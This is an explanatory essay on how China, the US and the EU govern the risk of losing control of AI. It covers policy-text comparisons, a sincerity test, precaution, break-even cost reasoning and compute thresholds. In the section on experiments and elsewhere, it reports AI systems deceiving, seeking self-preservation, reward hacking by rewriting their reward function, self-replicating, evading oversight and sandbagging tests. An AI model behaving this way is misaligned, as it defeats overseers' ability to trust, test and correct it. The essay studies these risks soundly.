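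Some of the same people are also involved at several stages between research and government. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists jointly recommended "red lines" for AI. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed a statement from these meetings and helps lead China's AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, another of the institute's leaders, briefed the Security Council in 2023 and, according to MIRI, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

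This is the best-documented of the six routes, and it explains similarities that would otherwise be odd, such as a Chinese standards committee asking for "alignment algorithms". It explains decisions less well. American scientists have given much the same warnings since 2023, but two presidents have responded in opposite ways. Governments may also use the same words for different things, as *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) argues about American, European and Chinese texts.

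### What officials gain from a grave warning

Securitisation, an idea from a group of security scholars known as the Copenhagen School, is the process by which officials present an issue as a grave threat that justifies unusual measures. As *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes it, a political actor claims that something important, such as the nation or the regime, faces an existential threat too urgent for normal procedures. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim and tolerates the measures. The theory applies whether the official is sincere or cynical.

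China has much standing to gain abroad. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, Stanford HAI reports. Chinese leaders have often paired their warnings with offers to lead. Xi's July speech proposed a global governance framework, and Ding offered in Davos to help write rules through the United Nations.

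The second version of TC260's framework fits this account less well. It has an official English translation, but it was released in September 2025 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. Sheehan and Singer point out that China used the UN General Assembly meetings the following week to present a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. They conclude that the framework was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. No unusual measures have followed, and by their account Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

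American officials have had more success presenting China as a security threat than presenting AI itself as one. *High vs. Low AGI* counts export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese investment and visa limits for Chinese researchers as successful securitisation, and each measure was justified by the danger from China.

### Trump's dismissals and Beijing's open models

After Anthropic's warnings in September 2026, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). He also said that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026). By 15 September he was calling fears of humanity's imminent extinction a "hoax". He said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails,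 calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order with AI safety and security among its principles, and Trump later revoked it. The type of political system does not easily explain this reversal, because both presidents had the same constitution, courts and nuclear weapons, and access to the same scientists. They differed in their supporters and their priorities. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans thought it important for the country to be the leader in AI, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Voters' views could therefore still explain the reversal if a president answers to his own party's voters rather than to the average respondent.

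Trump's remarks also fit the theory of securitisation, but with a rival country as the threat rather than a dangerous machine. He did not want the United States to lose its lead to China (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). But his administration has been more cautious than his language. It had already forced two models offline that summer, and later in September it signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies.

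Beijing's support for open-weight models is harder to explain, because a party that fears anything outside its control should hesitate to let developers publish models that nobody can recall. CERRE finds a preference for open source in China's 2017 AI plan and again in its "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. The 2025 framework did contain the first authoritative official discussion of the risks, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warned that flaws in an open model could spread to everything built on it and that criminals could train "malicious models". As a remedy, it proposed only to assess more carefully how flaws spread.

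A government worried about losing control of AI has good reasons to allow open models. They let Chinese factories and offices adopt AI quickly, and they earn China goodwill abroad. TRENDS Research's *AI Global Trends* describes China presenting the open model DeepSeek as a public good for the Global South. CERRE adds that China may favour open source because it lacks AI companies that dominate the world market. The fear may still be sincere, since officials may expect only later models to be able to escape. But for now they seem to rank it below growth and influence. If they are sincere, they should start to restrict publication as models approach the abilities in their own scenario.

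### Do closed systems have more disasters?

Some argue that a closed political system adds to the danger, because officials who may be punished for reporting failures hide them. Their superiors then fail to learn from those failures, the press cannot investigate, and the same fault turns up elsewhere. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made a similar case about China and AI in 2023. Chernobyl is the classic example. Soviet specialists knew before 1986 that inserting the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power, but nobody properly warned the operators, who pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods, shortly before the explosion. More recently, Chinese censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving technology.

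Critics reply that companies in democracies also hide things, and that competition gives them a motive. Boeing, under pressure from Airbus, left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manual for the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the plane, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. AI companies face similar pressure as they compete to release models. They treat their methods as trade secrets and keep their strongest systems in-house for a time, where only staff can see what goes wrong.

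Democracies have journalists, courts and employees who can speak out, as Jacob Coxon did about OpenAI and Anthropic. Such scrutiny usually exposes failures, but often after people have died. Learning of a fault that late still helps make the next aircraft safer, but it would help much less with an AI system that nobody could stop, because there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

The incidents of 2026 cannot settle the question. The one involving a Chinese model happened in Britain, so it does not show what Chinese developers would have reported at home. Any concealment would also hide the data needed for a comparison. Open weights may reduce the problem, because foreign researchers can examine a published Chinese model without the Chinese government's permission.

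### Similar worries, different ways of governing

CERRE places governments on two axes, which helps to explain why those with similar worries act so differently. The first axis is state control, which requires both the will and the ability to direct AI. A government that wants to control AI but cannot counts as weak. The second is private power, which runs from many companies with little influence to a few with a great deal.

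| Government | State control | Private power |
|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Dispersed, because companies serve the state's aims |
| United States (federal) | Growing since the 2025 Action Plan | Concentrated, but possibly moving towards the Chinese arrangement |
| European Union | Strong, through the AI Act | Concentrated, though competition law pushes the other way |
| Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore | Limited | Concentrated, and mostly in foreign hands |

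Where a few companies are powerful and the state is weak, many governments fear harmful or even catastrophic results. If the state is strong and companies obey it, officials may steer the technology badly because they know less about it than the people who build it. This adds to the argument about disasters, since a government can make serious mistakes even when nobody hides anything from it.

The scheme relies on judgement rather than measurement, which is a weakness. The word "dispersed" is also strange for a country with companies as large as Alibaba and Huawei, though CERRE means that such companies have little power independent of the state. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, although CERRE says its members are not responsible for the contents. The placement of the United States is tentative, because it depends on how one reads a plan that hardly mentions the role of private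 firms.

Even so, the scheme shows why governments with the same fear don't adopt the same rule. Suppose four governments worry about a model that resists being shut down. China can instruct its developers directly. The EU can write a legal duty and fine companies that break it. The United States can bargain with the companies, most of which are American. Japan worries about models that foreign firms build and run abroad, and may have to start by seeking talks with those firms.

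## How far official texts from different countries agree

Several research teams have measured how far governments agree by comparing what they publish. The results depend largely on how finely the researchers sort the text. China, the United States and the European Union share much the same worries when the categories are broad, but much of the agreement disappears when the categories are narrow or when researchers ask who must do what. Loss of control is among the subjects these studies measure least well.

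### Forty-four Chinese and American documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that officials from the two countries could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Sixteen of the 44 came from companies, which influence policy in both countries.

Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line in its original language and marked every passage that mentioned one of eight risks or one of a longer list of governance measures. They collected 241 Chinese quotations and 189 American ones. Their categories came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

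Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap in each category and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. "Strong" meant most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries. "Moderate" meant some overlap with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Agreement | Risks | Governance measures |
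|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

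The texts agree most on things that hardly anyone opposes, such as reliable systems and consultation. Liability, which could cost a company a lot of money, is in the bottom row.

Siddiqui and colleagues group loss of control with help in making weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion under dangerous capabilities, and they give the whole category a single grade of "moderate" agreement. Within it, they found fairly strong overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, which are discussed much more widely in the United States. Citing the study as evidence of moderate agreement on loss of control therefore overstates its findings.

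Even on weapons, Chinese and American officials agree less than they appear to. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but removed the reference from a later draft. A state-linked Chinese think tank tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but it treated this as forbidden content, grouped with gambling and pornography. American officials were asking whether a model would make a weapon easier to build than an internet search already did.

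The grades are careful judgements, but the team did not calculate how often its coders agreed beyond what chance would produce, which is the usual check on this kind of work. The American half of the sample also draws heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked after the team had finished its analysis.

### Earlier work, and what has changed since

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) also covers the EU, and it covers companies in more detail. The researchers listed every risk named in eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They did this by hand because they worried that a language model would invent things. They then grouped the 314 specific risks into 45 types, the types into 16 groups, and the groups under four main headings.

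Of the 45 types, the European and Chinese texts each covered 23, and Biden's order, the only American text, covered 20. The paper gives the number common to all three as seven but lists ten. The Chinese rule behind one of them, "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems", seems to concern the use of generative AI in sensitive services, such as automated control systems and critical infrastructure, rather than the loss of control that the name suggests. The researchers warn that texts that match at the broad levels can have little in common at the specific ones.

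Wasil and Durgin's 2024 collection includes statements only from people who acknowledge extreme risks. They searched Chinese sources for the term for artificial general intelligence and then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and selected statements by senior experts and officials. Besides the shared fears, they noted that the Chinese material focused on forbidden speech, while the American material discussed the government's new AI Safety Institute, which had no Chinese counterpart at the time.

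China now has such an institute. In September 2024, five months after Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents, TC260 published its scenario of AI seizing power. The researchers had found that Chinese developers knew of American tests for dangerous capabilities but did not yet use them systematically. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a later assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests had moved closer to American ones. The EU has listed loss of control in its Code of Practice, while the US president now dismisses fears of AI that the previous administration had written into policy. The finding that Americans discuss loss of control far more than the Chinese may no longer be true of the two governments, even if it still holds for their companies.

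### Measuring the company that words keep

Governments can use the word "safety" to mean different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, published in January 2026, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tried to detect such differences by looking at the surrounding words. They suspected that governments use similar language to present AI as a security threat, then turn that threat into something their existing institutions can handle. The texts they studied date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

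The researchers first cleaned the texts. Their software joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program split the Chinese texts into words using a list of more than 200 policy terms.

The software then moved a window 15 terms wide along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words often meet by accident, so the next step was to compare each pair's meetings with the number that chance alone would produce. The measure is called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

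NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 of them and "health" in 50. By chance, about five windows would contain both. If 25 do, the terms appear together five times as often as expected by chance, and the formula gives 0.44. A score of zero means the terms appear together no more often than expected by chance, and a score of one means neither term ever appears without the other.

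Guo and Zhang discarded pairs that scored below zero and linked the terms in each remaining pair to form a network. They made an exception for a few essential words, such as "AI" and "safety", which are so common that the formula gives them low scores. They used degree centrality, the proportion of other terms to which a term is directly linked, to find what each government treats as the main object of concern. Eigenvector centrality gives extra weight to links with well-connected terms, and they read it as a sign of where officials exercise power. They also listed the terms with the highest NPMI scores when paired with "safety", or with *anquan* in Chinese.

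| Jurisdiction | Most connected term | Highest eigenvector scores | Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk (0.367) | Conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | Health (0.517) |
| United States | Risk (0.388) | Education (0.437), employment (0.401), finance (0.401) | Robustness (0.383) |
| China | *Anquan* (0.286) | Generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460) | Stability (0.242) |

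Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as an engineered system whose failures each sector manages for itself, and China treats it as a service whose output must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" because the governments share a vocabulary but regulate different objects, so their rules cannot be compared on a common scale.

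The European result is based on a lot of text. "Safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975, and 715 windows contain both. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, which is how many a single use of a word produces as the window slides through a text, so the closest neighbour of "safety" in the American texts seems to rest on one use. The same is true of "reliability", the second closest. "Finance" occurs six times, and a few sentences listing the sectors where AI might do harm could explain its high score. The Chinese link between *anquan* and stability rests on about nine uses of "stability", which is better but still not many.

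Guo and Zhang publish no score for "control" in any of the three networks. Their study is about everyday AI regulation and offers little evidence about AI that nobody can stop. They also go too far in saying that technical adjustment cannot align such different systems. Governments can agree to forbid a particular act without sharing a concept of safety, as Biden and Xi did over AI and nuclear weapons.

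### Three phrases that seem to match

A researcher coding official texts could conclude that they agree on human control even when their provisions differ, as the three phrases below show. The European phrase comes from the Code of Practice, the Chinese one from TC260's security requirements for generative AI, and the American one from the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal.

| Text | Phrase | Who must act | What they must do |
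|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Developers of the most capable models who follow the Code | Assess the risk and reduce it |
| TC260 requirements | Models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify" | Providers of generative AI services | Treat such models with caution |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" | The US Department of Energy | Evaluate how likely such incidents are |

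A researcher coding the texts for "evasion of human control or oversight" could reasonably mark it as present in all three jurisdictions, and a chart of the results would then show them in complete agreement.

The texts differ in what they call for and from whom. The European text calls for developers to do work that an official could inspect. TC260 asks providers to be cautious, which a provider could claim to have been without running a single test. The senators' bill, if Congress passed it, would give a task to a government department. The wording also covers different systems. A model that copies itself on its user's instructions, and stops when told to, would concern TC260 but would not count as a loss of control under the European wording.

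The coder was right to mark all three texts as showing concern about machines escaping human control. Knowing this helps someone planning a first meeting between diplomats much more than it helps someone drafting a treaty.

### Which texts, and in whose words

Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their comparison because they wanted to know what each government tells its own people. Their grades therefore don't take into account the Bletchley Declaration, in which China and the United States accepted the same sentence about control. The researchers also left out state and city policies, although much American lawmaking on AI happens in the states. A study summarised in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* found local governments in China and the United States reaching similar answers to similar problems.

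Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy. They coded 74 strategies, excluding any that were not publicly available in English. Governments that publish in English are often writing partly for investors and diplomats, so this filter probably favours documents that sound alike.

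The same problem affects research on China. Wasil and Durgin used existing English translations whenever they found them, and they quote the Global AI Governance Initiative from the Chinese embassy's version. That text calls for worldwide cooperation and shared benefits. It is good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear, and it may well be sincere, but it is a poor guide to what Chinese regulators expect of companies. Guo and Zhang worked from Chinese originals but included the same initiative in their comparison with the AI Act, so some of the contrast they found may come from comparing a diplomatic text with a statute.

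Larger samples don't remove these problems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses language models to sort about 1,000 documents from the AGORA archive, most of which are US federal documents in English. The models also tend to mark a document as covering a risk when it only uses governance language. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

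### Mentions and duties

A government can mention a risk without acting on it. The AIR 2024 researchers found 23 types of risk in European law when they included recitals, the passages that explain a law's aims without binding anyone. When they counted only risks with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, they found seven. Faveri and Bhasin found a similar gap between broad language and specific aims. Of the 74 strategies they studied, 68 endorse the ethical use of AI, but only 23 include a goal on human rights.

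A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, rates how strongly 21 laws, declarations and company policies address 29 risks. A risk scores zero if the text doesn't mention it, one for a mention, two for specific provisions and three for provisions backed by enforcement. Alignment and control had the highest average score of the eight areas of risk, at 1.04, barely more than a mention. The AI Act scored 1.3 in that area, and Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scored 2.3. These are one person's ratings, but the scores and the reasoning behind them are public.

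In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined each provision in the rules of governments without a frontier developer, including the EU. They recorded who had to act and with what legal force. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject, so readers can tell a real gap from something the coders missed. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Nobody has published a comparison of China and the United States using this method, and one would be more informative than another count of shared themes.

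Even a binding rule does not show how much a government cares about one risk compared with its other aims. The two governments' AI action plans, which Just Security compared, both give high priority to spreading AI through the economy and winning markets abroad. A paragraph on losing control carries less weight in a plan meant mainly to speed up the spread of AI.

### A cost test for sincerity

Governments have reasons to exaggerate their worries, such as gaining authority, and reasons to hide them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* addresses the general problem that people cannot credibly reveal their private views when everyone knows they have a motive to mislead. The usual remedy is to look for statements that people would lose something by making falsely. CSET recommends that policymakers make commitments that would lose them political support, reputation or money if they backed down.

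One way to test a government's stated worry about losing control of AI is to check whether it accepts a delay, an expense or a restriction because of that worry.

A rule is stronger evidence of a government's fear when it burdens the government itself or an industry that the government wants to see grow. A country with no frontier developers gives up little by calling for strict limits on them. So a European rule that falls mainly on American companies is weaker evidence of fear than the same rule would be if the United States adopted it, although the rule may also burden Europeans by delaying their access to new models.

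A costly measure is evidence that a government fears losing control of AI only if that fear is the reason for the measure. American controls on chip exports cost American firms sales, but officials justified them by citing the danger from China. Chinese providers spend money on monitoring users and suspending those who keep entering forbidden prompts because of the party's rules on speech.

Most of the official statements on control come from governments that have declined to make sacrifices for the sake of caution or have not yet had to choose. The Bletchley Declaration asked developers for plans and committed governments to very little. Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to prevent loss of control did not by itself require China to give anything up. Caution about open-weight models would have required a large sacrifice, and China's 2025 framework proposed further assessment of them but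 no limits on their publication.

The Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models offline comes closest to showing that the US government will accept economic harm to keep AI under human control. The decision hurt a leading American company during a race that the president says he wants to win. It is strong evidence if officials feared that the models would escape human direction. If they instead feared that hackers or a rival state would use the models, it shows only that Washington will accept such harm to prevent misuse.

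A government that fails the test may still be sincere. Failing shows how the worry ranks among that government's other aims at the time, and the ranking can change. The test also misses sacrifices that outsiders can't see. A Chinese regulator, for example, could hold back a model for months because of this fear and never publish the reason.

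## Making rules before the harm is known

A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI has to decide what to do about a harm nobody has seen. Aviation regulators can study crashes, and drug regulators can count side effects. For loss of control, officials have laboratory experiments, the incidents of 2026 and a contested theory about how capable machines would behave.

### What the experiments show

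*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic check of the experiments. It grades 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025, looking for eight properties that theorists consider necessary for a system to escape control. They include agency (the ability to plan and act alone), reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designer did not intend) and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did).

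Three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They scored each criterion "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study had even one "insufficient" score, they rated its evidence "speculative". If most of its scores were "proceed with caution", they rated the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the result went against it. If most were "reasonable", they rated the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The team then worked out how a stricter or more generous scorer might have judged the same studies.

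| Property | Studies | Judgement | Stricter scorer | More generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation | 2 each | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
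| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It is not a probability, and it does not mean "unlikely".

The most common weakness was realism, and no study scored "reasonable" on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. A few models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time, and further training did not eliminate it. But ordinary training may never create the conditions that led to it. The two studies of replication reached opposite conclusions. Better experiments may not make the results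 realistic enough, because the most realistic test of whether a model can escape would be to let it try, which responsible researchers won't do.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the team chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Given both facts, a reader would expect a more alarming verdict than the team reached. The bigger problem is that findings about models from mid-2025 are a poor guide to those of late 2026, especially on situational awareness, where the judgement depends most on who does the scoring. The incidents of 2026 have since provided some of the realism the experiments lacked.

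Uuk and colleagues recommend that governments keep monitoring these properties and pay for better tests, without taking resources from work on risks with stronger evidence. They also want regulators to demand less evidence for risks with complicated causes, because these risks will look poorly supported even when they are just as dangerous as others. A sceptic could fairly reply that this relaxes the standard of evidence for the claims that are hardest to check.

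### Would a capable system seek power?

Theory might make up for thin evidence. The best-known argument is that money, computers and continued operation help with almost any goal, so capable agents with very different goals would all tend to pursue power, and some would take it from humans. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it no matter what they have to give up for it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who uses instrumental convergence to support fears of catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would value power enough to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in exchange.

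In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places there. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. Adding places to the room increases the share of assignments in which staying on is better. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most possible rewards, it is better to keep options open.

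Thorstad replies that counting possible goals does not show which goals training will produce. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", where the agent can move among many harmless activities, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, it contains ten of the twelve possible outcomes, and by the same counting most agents would walk into it. The problem would then be easy to solve. If a defender objects that a clever agent would see no real difference between Dreamland and being off, then counting outcomes is a bad way to predict what agents do. Avoiding shutdown is also far from disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that one leads to the other.

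Thorstad's case is weaker where it relies on the good sense of language models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a question is poor evidence of what an agent will do during a long task, which is why Uuk and colleagues prefer tests of behaviour. A regulator also has less to prove than Thorstad demands, because one badly misaligned system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most were harmless.

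Thorstad shows that the leading arguments for the danger fall short, but not that the danger is small. He wants the arguments to be strong enough to justify the policy attention they receive. How strong they must be depends on what a government is entitled to do while it is unsure.

### Precaution, and the trouble with waiting

The classic justification for regulating before a harm is known is the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which calls for "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The European Commission set out its own approach in 2000. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper on legal personhood for AI, draws three conditions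 from it. There must be scientific uncertainty, the possible harm must be serious or irreversible, and inaction must carry a greater risk than a proportionate measure would. Loss of control easily meets the first two, so most of the dispute is about the third.

Some people use the term "precautionary principle" for a much stronger rule than the one in the Rio Declaration. Under this rule, nobody may introduce a technology until its developers prove it harmless, which no developer of a general-purpose model could do. The philosopher Max More complained that the principle is good only for stopping technological progress. That is a fair criticism of the stronger rule, but not of the Rio version.

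A more serious objection is that caution has its own risks. Slowing AI could delay a medicine or let a less careful country take the lead. Defenders of caution reply that a delayed medicine still arrives, whereas a loss of control could be permanent. This reply is weaker if the less careful country takes the lead and then loses control of its AI.

Another objection is that if precaution applies only above some level of probability, officials must know whether a risk exceeds that level, and under deep uncertainty they often can't. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this point about the welfare of AI systems, but it applies equally here. The best reply is to choose measures whose burdens are small enough to make them worthwhile even at the low end of the credible estimates.

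David Collingridge described the problem with waiting for certainty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, may be especially severe for AI. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continues, developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on equipment too small for any government to monitor.

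Collingridge recommended trial and error rather than early government bans. He favored small steps and flexible designs, so that people could learn quickly while mistakes still did little harm. This approach works well when someone can still correct a mistake, but a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after publishing it.

### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows how likely a harm must be before a rule is worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs *c* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *H*. If the loss would otherwise occur with probability *p*, the rule saves *p* × *r* × *H* on average. It pays for itself when

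*p* > *c* ÷ (*r* × *H*)

Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $2 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Its expected benefit is $1 trillion multiplied by the chance of the loss without the rule, so the rule is worth having if that chance is above one in 500.

Experts can fall on both sides of that line. An expert who puts the chance at 5 per cent expects the rule to save $50 billion, while one who puts it at 0.01 per cent expects it to save $100 million and waste the other $1.9 billion. Real forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ at least as widely. The ratings from Uuk and colleagues are not probabilities, so they cannot resolve this disagreement.

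An official who averages the two forecasts will nearly always side with the worried expert. In this example, the rule is justified if the official gives that expert about a 4 per cent chance of being right. Sceptics have good reason to dislike this, because anyone can justify almost any rule by naming a large enough disaster. But they would do better to challenge *r*, the share of the risk the rule removes, than *p*. If the rule removed only 0.1 per cent of the risk, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2 per cent to 20 per cent. If it drove development to a country with weaker safeguards, *r* could be negative and the rule would do harm at any probability.

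Officials might also learn something by waiting. Suppose an official gives the worried expert a one-in-ten chance of being right. Adopting the rule now brings an expected net gain of about $3.1 billion. Suppose also that a year of testing would settle the dispute, and the official would adopt the rule only if the worried expert turned out to be right. Nine times out of ten, nobody would have to pay the rule's $2 billion cost. If there were no danger during that year, waiting would raise the expected gain to $4.8 billion, leaving aside the cost of the tests. But if more than about a third of the danger fell within the year, acting at once would be better.

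Waiting is also riskier when the harm can't be undone. What officials learn by waiting a year is useless if the system has escaped by then and nobody can stop it. Rules can have irreversible effects too, since repealing one won't revive a company it closed, but that loss is much smaller than the one officials fear.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) suggests making a loss of control easier to recover from. Where regaining control would be impossible, governments could try to make it possible, even if doing so would be very harmful. For instance, they could give people physical switches, which no software can override, to shut down energy infrastructure. Gruetzemacher considers this politically easier than slowing AI development. However, cutting power on a large scale could kill many people.

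### Why early rules count operations

Early rules use a measurable proxy for danger, usually the amount of computation used in training, because companies would not know which models a law on "dangerous models" covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why regulators choose computation. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Small firms are mostly exempt because they cannot afford enough computation to reach the threshold.

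A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text from which a model learns. The six covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

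This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶, so the same model would trigger the stricter duties in the EU but not in California. Some real models also fall between the two thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and gives an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Regulators also have to decide which computation counts towards the threshold. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers must include computation used to generate private training data, even data they later discard, but may leave out failed experiments and safety tests. The guidelines allow their estimate to be off by 30 per cent, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, could be over it. A model above the threshold is only presumed to belong in the stricter category.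 The Commission can accept a developer's argument that it does not, and can also place a model below the threshold in that category.

### Where the count goes wrong

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. At the slow end of the range in *The Closing Window*, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. At the fast end, that drop would happen in less than seven months. A fixed computation threshold then misses models that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

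Developers can also improve a model's abilities with computation outside its original training run. A model can reason for longer or try a problem many times, which uses computation only when somebody runs it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that might need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that works longer on each answer. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the Commission's guidelines do not count the computation that went into the large one. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted".

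At the same time, the EU's threshold now covers more models than it needs to. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires raising the threshold as the industry grows. But a regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. A government has to choose between these aims because a single threshold can't serve both.

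Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would leave out its tendencies and what its users give it access to. Most researchers therefore treat computation as a first filter and want a more direct measure of the danger to follow it. Testing what a model can do is the obvious next step, but official tests share the weaknesses that Uuk and colleagues found in experiments, and a model may deliberately underperform.

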